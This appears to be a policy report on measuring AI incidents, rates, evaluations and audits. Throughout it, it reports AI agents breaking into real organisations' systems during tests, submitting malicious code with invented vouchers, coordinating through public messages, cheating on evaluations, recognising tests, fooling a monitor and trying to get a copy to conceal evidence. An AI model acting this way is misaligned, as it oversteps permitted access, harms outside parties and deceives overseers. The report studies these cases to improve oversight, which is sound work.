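Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, hoped that companies and governments would share incidents from their own records, but eight years later few do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026), he attributes much of this to liability. A person who sues for damages must show harm, and an incident record describes harm. In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents through discovery, so an engineer's frank account of how a product hurt someone may become evidence for the plaintiff.

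McGregor points to a March 2026 jury verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a social media addiction case, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. He thinks many companies collect "incident analogues" instead of incident reports. These analogues, such as user complaints and bug reports, contain some of the same information without the word "harm". He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability.

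McGregor bases this argument about incentives on his conversations with companies and governments, and he does not measure how much these incentives reduce reporting. The argument fits California's later use of OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. If McGregor is right, the number of voluntary reports could fall after a big verdict even if AI systems were failing more often.

McGregor proposes that governments start with security incidents. Officials have helped coordinate information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies mostly accept that this benefits everyone. Collecting evidence of harmful products is politically harder because it exposes powerful companies to lawsuits. He would have governments label the data clearly as security incidents, build their capacity, and later extend the system to other harms. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress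 that June, because it begins with definitions and voluntary measures.

The proposal suits the escapes of 2026 unusually well because security staff already know how to record an agent's entry into someone else's computer system, whatever the agent was trying to do. It would do less for the people in the 11 entries that Atherton grouped under chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks. It also wouldn't remove the fear of lawsuits, since the victim of a break-in can sue too.

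CSET argues for a broader system that combines mandatory reporting of certain incidents by companies, voluntary reporting of others by individuals and groups, and submissions from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each channel is inadequate by itself, according to CSET. In health care, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Mandatory reporting captures only what the law defines, and the public can report only what is visible outside the company.

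CSET also recommends that all channels use a standard set of fields and that an independent agency investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport safety boards do. Its account of the gap is out of date because CSET could find no significant American legislation on AI incident reporting at the time. But much of its argument still holds because California's definition is narrow. For example, nobody had to report the Epoch AI case.

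McGregor's objection applies most strongly to CSET's voluntary channel, which would need some legal protection to attract candid reports from large developers. The two proposals are otherwise compatible. A government could start with mandatory reports of security incidents and add the other channels as it learned to handle them.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

If separate channels covered the same kind of event, researchers could also use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many events were on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

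The formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the numbers of entries on the two lists, m is the number that appear on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 60 are on both. The second list includes 60 of the first list's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 1,000. Together the lists contain 440 different incidents (200 + 300 − 60), so 560 would be missing from both.

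The method works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. The AIID and the OECD's monitor fail this condition because both depend on the news. Suppose again that there were 1,000 incidents, but the press covered only 400. One list includes half of those (200) and the other three-quarters (300). If the two selections from the covered incidents are independent, 150 incidents will be on both lists. The formula then gives 200 × 300 / 150 = 400, which is the number of incidents the press covered and leaves out the other 600.

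| Situation (1,000 real incidents) | First list | Second list | Recognised as shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 200 | 300 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Both lists rely on the same press coverage | 200 | 300 | 150 | 400 |
| Independent lists, but analysts overlook 20 matches | 200 | 300 | 40 | 1,500 |

The last row shows an error in the other direction. The two databases have their own titles and summaries and define the boundaries of an incident differently, so analysts could easily fail to recognise the same event in both. They would also have to remove the OECD's hazards first. Because errors in opposite directions can offset each other, an estimate from these two databases could look plausible by accident.

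Pairing the AIID with MIT's tracker would be even worse. Every incident on the tracker comes from the AIID, so m equals the tracker's total and the formula returns the size of the AIID, which an unwary analyst would take to mean that no incidents were missing.

A better pair would be a press-based database and developers' confidential reports to a state, if both used the same definition of an incident. The two would still not be fully independent, because developers are also more likely to report an event that is big enough to make the news. Officials could treat the resulting estimate as a probable minimum if they were confident in the matching of incidents between the two sources.

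### Uses that survive

These biases matter little when the question is whether a type of failure exists, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it does. In his roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton pointed out a cluster of incidents involving agents. One coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on something else, and another deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. An official who read this in May could have asked frontier developers how they limited what their agents could access, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

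Entries can also prompt investigations. The entry on Epoch AI's website names the evaluator but not the models, so a regulator would know whom to ask for the missing details. The evaluator might also provide the number of tests, which the databases do not record.

The databases cannot measure how often frontier models fail, or even reliably show whether failures are rising. Atherton's roundup for February to April listed 12 incidents under agents and cybersecurity, and the one for May to July listed 11, even though hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face in the later period. The drop is not good evidence that agents became safer, because his categories changed slightly between the two roundups and he processed several agent incidents from late July too late to include them.

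## Turning incident counts into rates with test and deployment records

If agent incidents fall from 12 in one quarter to 11 in the next, agents may have become slightly safer, or much safer if people used them three times as much in the second quarter. Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of use as the denominator. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of this measure the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

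If reported harms double in a year, Santoro argues, AI systems may be failing more often, people may be using them more, somebody may have become better at noticing failures, or victims may be reporting more of them. The formula for recorded incidents covers all four possibilities:

observed count = true rate × exposure × detection probability

The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a failure multiplied by the chance that they then report it. In an invented example, people use a system a million times a year and it fails 100 times. Somebody notices half of the failures and reports 40% of those, so the official count is 20. Doubling the usage, the failure rate, the share of failures noticed, or the share of those reported would double the count.

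| | Failures per million uses | Uses | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Actual failures | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 1 million | 50% | 40% | 100 | 20 |
| System fails more often | 200 | 1 million | 50% | 40% | 200 | 40 |
| More use | 100 | 2 million | 50% | 40% | 200 | 40 |
| Better detection | 100 | 1 million | 100% | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| More reporting | 100 | 1 million | 50% | 80% | 100 | 40 |

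The system became less reliable in only one of these cases. In the last two, no more people were harmed than before, and a government that responded with penalties would mainly encourage companies to report less.

Knowing how much a system is used does not correct for unrecorded failures. An official who knew that use had doubled could divide 40 reports by 2 million uses and get 20 failures per million. The true rate is 100 per million, because four-fifths of failures never reach the official count.

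### Crashes per million miles

Santoro considers driverless cars the one area of AI largely without the denominator problem, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

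That comparison already contains several adjustments. In one, Waymo raised the human rate because human drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The correction is a national estimate and may not fit each city.

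Location matters more. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its own cars drive. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Comparing rates can also mislead if they count different units. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company that counted its crashed vehicles and compared the result with 1.9 would look almost twice as dangerous as it should. Someone who compared the number of agents involved in break-ins at one developer with the number of break-ins at another would make the same mistake.

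The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, close to Waymo's figure. For crashes of all kinds serious enough to compare, the rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The two studies are not fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that Waymo files. But Waymo's method has passed peer review, in Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

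Santoro gives mandatory reporting some of the credit for these data, but the federal rule for automated vehicles, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, covers only crashes. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA, the road safety regulator, how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA does not adjust its crash counts for exposure. When Espeland (2026), who works at NHTSA, presented 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, she said she was making no safety claims. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every company.

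The crash records also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS excluded 25% of those it examined because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or no crash had occurred. It then set aside 78% of the rest as less severe than the crashes people usually report to the police, leaving about one record in six. Since June 2025, the reporting rule has had a damage threshold for minor crashes, so counts could fall even if cars are no safer.

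Detection varies by manufacturer too, especially for driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. Similarly, an AI developer that logs more of what its agents do may report more incidents simply because it detects more of them.

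### Anthropic's seven runs

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents involving six runs. In each incident, a model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

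The search had missed some transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did). Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR's independent review, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic counts seven runs in total, with four against the same company in one incident and one in each of the other three.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, dates the results to 9 September.

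These figures yield two very different rates:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 43 per million runs

7 ÷ 481,000,000 ≈ 0.015 per million transcripts

The rate from the first review is about 2,900 times the rate from the wider search, although the models had done nothing new in between. The wider search included training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs from subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). Most of these had little chance of producing a break-in, and Anthropic could have lowered the rate further by adding transcripts of unrelated tasks such as translation. The two rates also use different units, since one run can produce several transcripts.

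For a regulator concerned about break-ins during cybersecurity tests, 43 per million is by far the more relevant figure, but it is incomplete. It leaves out the January run and the other transcripts that the first search missed, and Anthropic has not said how many of those there were. It also includes every run where internet access was possible, not just those where the connection was open. If the connection had been open in only 1,400 runs (an invented number), the rate among those would be about 4,300 per million.

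It helps to split the rate in two:

break-ins per run = share of runs with an open connection × share of those in which the agent breaks in

A developer can bring the share of open connections close to zero by sealing its test environments, and the overall rate will fall even if agents that get online are as likely to break in as before. When Anthropic simulated a misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic designed the simulation to provoke this behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary tests. But they show that a rate of 43 per million doesn't measure how safely the models behave once they are online.

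Detection was poor before July. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of test transcripts, after the fact (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. If a state official had asked for a count in June, Anthropic would presumably have answered zero. The count was three by the end of July and four by September, although the fourth incident to be counted had happened first.

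There may be more incidents than the review found. The wide search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test of a search method. Claude also did the second stage of the review, and a model's own account of its actions can mislead a reviewer. In separate tests, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also leaves out milder events. In August, Anthropic mentioned several other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system.

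### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found a much higher rate in a single cybersecurity test in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

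| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure of 8% depends on which models AISI tested most. It might have been around 21% if AISI had tested only Mythos 5, and it would have been about 1% without Mythos 5.

AISI also listed 19 separate actions, but that count is a poor numerator for an incident rate. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and AISI says they were not separate incidents. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

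AISI's eight per cent, or about 82,000 per million, is roughly 1,900 times the 43 per million from Anthropic's first review. Much of the gap comes from what each organisation counted. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted cases in which a model got into a real system. The denominators also differ, because AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access, while many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may have had none.

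The rate is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. AISI asked the agents to attack a simulated network and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Errors in some prompts made the task appear to have no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Almost none of these conditions apply when someone asks a released model to tidy a spreadsheet. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

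Even a very low incident rate in ordinary use could produce many incidents, because ordinary use involves far more sessions than testing does. One incident in ten million sessions would mean 100 incidents in a billion sessions. AISI's figure is most useful to other organisations that run similar tests under similar conditions, and they have good reason to worry about it.

### Choosing what to divide by

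Medicine has the same difficulty in choosing a denominator. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: model outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to a model's recommendation, and patient visits in which an AI system is running. A hypothetical hospital with 12 harmful outcomes in a year, 3 million outputs, 40,000 such decisions and 10,000 such visits could report 4 harmful outcomes per million outputs, 0.3 per thousand decisions or 1.2 per thousand visits.

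Santoro points out that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible. He also warns that none of these rates could show whether the AI caused the harm, since that would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

For frontier models, the main candidates suit different problems.

| Exposure | Problem it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Poor set-up or supervision of tests | A one-minute run counts as much as a 34-hour run |
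| Agent-hours | Hazards that grow the longer an agent works | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Runs with network access | Break-ins to outside systems | Developers may not know which runs had access |
| Users | Harm to individuals, such as fraud or a mental health crisis | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Tokens | Faults in what a model writes, such as invented facts | The rate falls if models become wordier |

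For a rule against break-ins, the incident rate should mainly count runs with network access, because an agent with no connection cannot enter anyone else's system. But developers can't identify those runs from their settings alone. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access in the tests that led to the four incidents, so a count based on its records would have left out those runs. Developers would have to test the connection at the start of each run and log the result. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

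Officials should also collect agent-hours, because run lengths vary widely. The seven Anthropic runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

The choice of rate also affects who is held responsible under a rule. Break-ins per run with an open connection mostly reflect how the model behaves, which is the developer's responsibility. The share of supposedly sealed runs that turn out to have a connection reflects how well the environment was built and checked. At Anthropic, those responsible for that work included an outside company, Irregular, which had built the environments for all four incidents. A regulator that published only break-ins per run could not tell whether the model or the environment needed fixing.

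### A rate from consumer use

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate implied roughly 560,000 people a week.

OpenAI wrote definitions of the warning signs and applied them to data from real conversations. It called the result an initial analysis and cautioned that, because such conversations are so rare, small differences in method could change the numbers a lot. It also reported that about 0.01% of messages showed these signs. A newspaper could accurately print either figure, though one is seven times the other.

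The formula at the start of this section leaves out false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when those cases are rare. Suppose 700 of a million users are in crisis. A classifier (software that sorts conversations into categories) finds 90% of them, or 630, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The company would report about 1,630 people in crisis, more than twice the true number, even though its classifier is right about nearly every user. Human reviewers could correct the estimate by checking a sample of the flagged conversations and a much larger sample of the unflagged ones.

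The OpenAI figure is also not an incident rate. Many of these people would have been unwell whether or not they used ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them. Researchers would need a rate for similar people who do not use ChatGPT to find out whether it makes crises more common, much as Waymo needs a rate for human drivers. The published percentages are more useful for planning, because they give a rough idea of how many people a rule on crisis responses would affect each week.

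### Sorting incidents by rate and scale

For many types of AI harm, nobody can calculate even a disputed rate. In Santoro's example, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes. With deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), there is no agreement on whether to count files, viewers or situations in which a fake could do damage.

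MIT FutureTech, a research group, is working on this with the AI Incident Database and Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. According to Santoro, they want to classify each type of incident by phase (rare, rapidly growing or endemic), based on estimates of, for example, how often it causes harm and how widely people use the AI systems involved. Santoro advises the project, so he is not neutral about its promise.

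The main advantage of this approach is that it may work with rough numbers. Suppose reports of one type of fraud rose tenfold while use of the relevant tools grew two- to fourfold. Growth in use could explain only part of the increase. The remaining factor of 2.5 to 5 would have to come from a higher rate of fraud per use, or from better detection and reporting. An official could start investigating without waiting for a precise measure of use.

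The phases would help less in deciding how much an incident type matters. Break-ins by escaped agents would probably count as rare on any denominator that includes ordinary use, but a single one could do more damage than thousands of common failures, so a regulator would need to consider severity separately. The classification could also inherit the AI Incident Database's bias towards harms that make the news.

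### Who can check the figures

Outsiders can check the driverless-car figures much better than any of the others.

| Rate | Who holds the records | What is public | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes per million miles | Waymo, and the regulator for crash reports | Crash identifiers, mileage by location, human comparison data | The crash count and the calculation, but not the mileage itself |
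| Anthropic's break-ins per run or transcript | Anthropic | Totals, descriptions and one full transcript | The division only |
| AISI's share of runs with unsanctioned action | AISI | Runs and actions for the main models, and a technical report | The division only |
| OpenAI's share of users showing signs of crisis | OpenAI | Percentages and a short account of the method | Almost nothing |

A researcher can download Waymo's list of crashes, match each one to the regulator's public file and recalculate the rates. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for its 141,006 runs without special access, which METR has under a private agreement. Privacy is a good reason to withhold ChatGPT conversations, and test transcripts can reveal how to attack real companies, but neither reason applies to totals, such as the number of runs per month with a working internet connection.

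The totals might still be commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to judge how much testing a developer does and perhaps when its next model is due. Developers could give the regulator exact numbers and publish only broad ranges. IIHS also recommends practices that would suit AI records, including keeping one up-to-date record for each event and using identifiers that stay the same across data releases. If developers put the same identifier in an incident report and in the run log, officials could match the incidents in the numerator to the runs in the denominator.

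The detection probability, meaning the share of break-ins that a developer's search finds, would still be missing. To estimate it, an outside team could plant 100 realistic transcripts of simulated break-ins among the developer's records and count how many the search finds. If it found 80, the detection probability would be about 80%, and seven known runs would suggest a true total of about nine. The estimate would be too high if the planted cases were easier to spot than real ones, so the team should include some in which the model argues convincingly that nothing around it is real. Random spot checks would not supply the detection probability, because at 43 break-ins per million runs, a sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including even one.

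## What audits and model evaluations can measure

Officials can calculate an incident rate only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Evaluations and audits produce numbers earlier, but these can measure different things: a model's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do in a given situation), or the developer's practice (what the developer does to prevent harm).

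Capability evaluations can measure whether a model is able to break into computer systems. Other evaluations can test how likely it is to do so without authorization, and an audit can check whether the developer keeps a record of who has access to the model. Readers can learn little about the risk of a break-in from the capability results alone.

| | Example of a metric | Rule it could support | What it leaves out |
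|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of attempts in which a model takes over a simulated company network | Extra duties once a model can do something dangerous | Whether the model would do it uninvited |
| Propensity | Share of runs in which an agent goes beyond its instructions | Live monitoring, limits on access, or conditions for release | How often the situation arises in real use |
| Practice | Share of test environments that an independent party has checked | A duty to follow a safety framework, enforced by audits | Whether the practice prevents harm |

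The American frontier AI laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. A capability threshold would be more closely related to the danger, but a model's measured capability depends heavily on how evaluators run and score the test.

### How scoring moves a capability baseline

Two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy test, a simulated network, in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the tests it uses to track hacking ability over time. Under that limit, a typical run would have ended about 3% of the way through, and AISI might have recorded no successes. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

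A regulator could publish a second result under a generous limit to show what a well-funded attacker could do. That would cost more, but a government can afford $168 a run.

How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

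| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 67% (4 of 6) if the evaluators leave out the cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so it would probably be below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours otherwise.

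None of these methods is clearly right. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task without one, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with skill it may not have. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

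If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method and covered under the other two. At the standard method's 11.3 hours, it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, but at 270 hours it would look far ahead of both. If officials scored the baseline year by one method and the next year by another, they could report a 24-fold rise in capability when the model had not changed.

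METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but a regulator who did the same would take part of its baseline from the figures of a company it regulates.

### A propensity test of GPT-6 Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes a propensity test that AISI ran before OpenAI released the model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. The researchers wanted to know how often an agent given a difficult cybersecurity task would attack outside software projects that nobody had asked it to touch.

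The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In a typical scenario, earlier attempts at the task had failed and the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. Other models simulated the results of everything the agent did, so it could not reach any real system. The researchers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

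According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a complete attack that was unrequested and out of scope. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

These percentages come from scenarios that AISI designed to draw out the behaviour, and nobody knows what share of real work resembles them, so they are not incident rates. OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of what the agents did, but some runs reached their limit while an attack was still in progress, so longer runs might have produced higher percentages. The evaluation is like a crash test, which lets engineers compare cars but doesn't show how often drivers crash. Extrapolating from it to wide use takes further assumptions.

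The result also depends on the wording of the task. Souly and colleagues retested GPT-6 Astra on the ten scenarios where it had most often gone out of scope in early testing. With the standard instructions, it took unsanctioned action against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%). The rate differed by a larger factor between these two sets of instructions than between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

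In 82% of runs in those ten scenarios, the agent asked for permission to take a specific action. It always received the same automatic message, a common default in such tests, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this as permission. Agents might attack less often if developers had a person answer these requests, but AISI's simulation can't show by how much because no person ever answered.

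The two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
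|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | More than four times as many |
| OpenAI: serious flags in about 54,000 tasks | 73 | 34 | About half as many |

Both results could be correct. OpenAI simulated everyday work, while AISI simulated a rare and difficult situation, and a model might behave better in one and worse in the other. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in its result. Even within OpenAI's data, the result depends on what counts as misbehaviour. Socket notes that GPT-6 Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

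AISI's scenarios are much more relevant to a rule on containing agents during cybersecurity tests. But officials should choose the scenarios before the next model exists, or each side will pick the test that suits it.

Nor can officials infer propensity from capability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which every model attempted to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

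- GPT-5.4: 14.1% of runs
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

AISI thinks the details of how a developer trains a model matter more than the model's raw ability. The rates include only the attempts that AISI's monitoring software caught, so the true rates may be higher.

### When a model recognises the test

There is good evidence that models sometimes work out that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified errors in AISI's simulation, and claimed to have found others that the researchers could not confirm. OpenAI lists awareness of evaluations as a limitation of its own results. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw had identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test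 environment, despite AISI's initial precautions, and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Recognising a test can bias a model's propensity result in either direction. The model might behave better, as many drivers do near a speed camera. It might also behave worse because it concludes that nobody real can get hurt. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, though they still find its behaviour concerning. Capability results have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

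A model might learn to behave differently in tests than in real use, even if no one intends it to. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed diesel cars to do this, with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Similarly, an auditor would compare a model's test results with logs of its real use, which usually have to come from the developer.

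Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes a fall in their measured propensity to misbehave hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A regulator who saw the misbehaviour rate fall from 30% to 3% would therefore need to know how well the monitoring worked in both years before crediting a rule with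 the improvement.

### Scoring what developers do

Developers' safety practices are easier to measure because there are only a few large developers, much of the evidence is in published documents, and an assessor does not have to wait for a rare event or estimate how much people use a model. Officials could record within a few weeks which developers had published a safety framework, named a person responsible for it and hired an outside evaluator. They could later use this compliance baseline to measure how far a law had changed developers' behaviour.

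The best-known scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index uses a panel of experts to grade nine developers from A+ to F on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Best grade | Developers with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
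| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Developers did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which means preparing for the most severe AI failures. A law that mainly requires companies to publish documents would therefore address the area where they already do best.

Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they scored 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, which may account for some or all of the improvement. The current harms domain, for example, went from five indicators to nine.

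All three scores rose even though the reviewers said these companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. An average over 37 indicators can hide the loss of one important commitment. It also combines documented harms, which are outcomes, with domains that mostly describe companies' practices.

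The index applies the institute's criteria, so a developer can receive an F for falling short of what the institute's experts expect without having broken any promise. To measure whether companies do what they say, an assessor would instead list the commitments in each company's safety framework and check each one.

Under that method, a developer can raise its score by deleting commitments it has broken. If it makes ten commitments and keeps eight, it scores 80%. Deleting the other two raises its score to 100%, although it has not changed how it works. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to make fewer or vaguer commitments. Assessors could close much of this loophole by scoring each company against its framework as it stood on a fixed date and listing every later deletion separately.

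Even a perfect compliance score would not show that a practice works. For example, a compliance baseline taken in June 2026 would probably have recorded Anthropic's cybersecurity tests as isolated from the internet, even though some connections were open. An auditor would have found this only by testing the connections.

### Who would do the audits

Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, will mostly measure developers' practices. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which compares the Illinois law with California's plans, auditors must report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. They can see all the materials they reasonably need. The state's attorney general can read the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. The committee's list of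 required contents doesn't require auditors to count incidents or test runs, though they could choose to.

The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few may exist for frontier AI. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing a California bill. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the committee also thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits and by what standards. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits, but the version Newsom signed did not.

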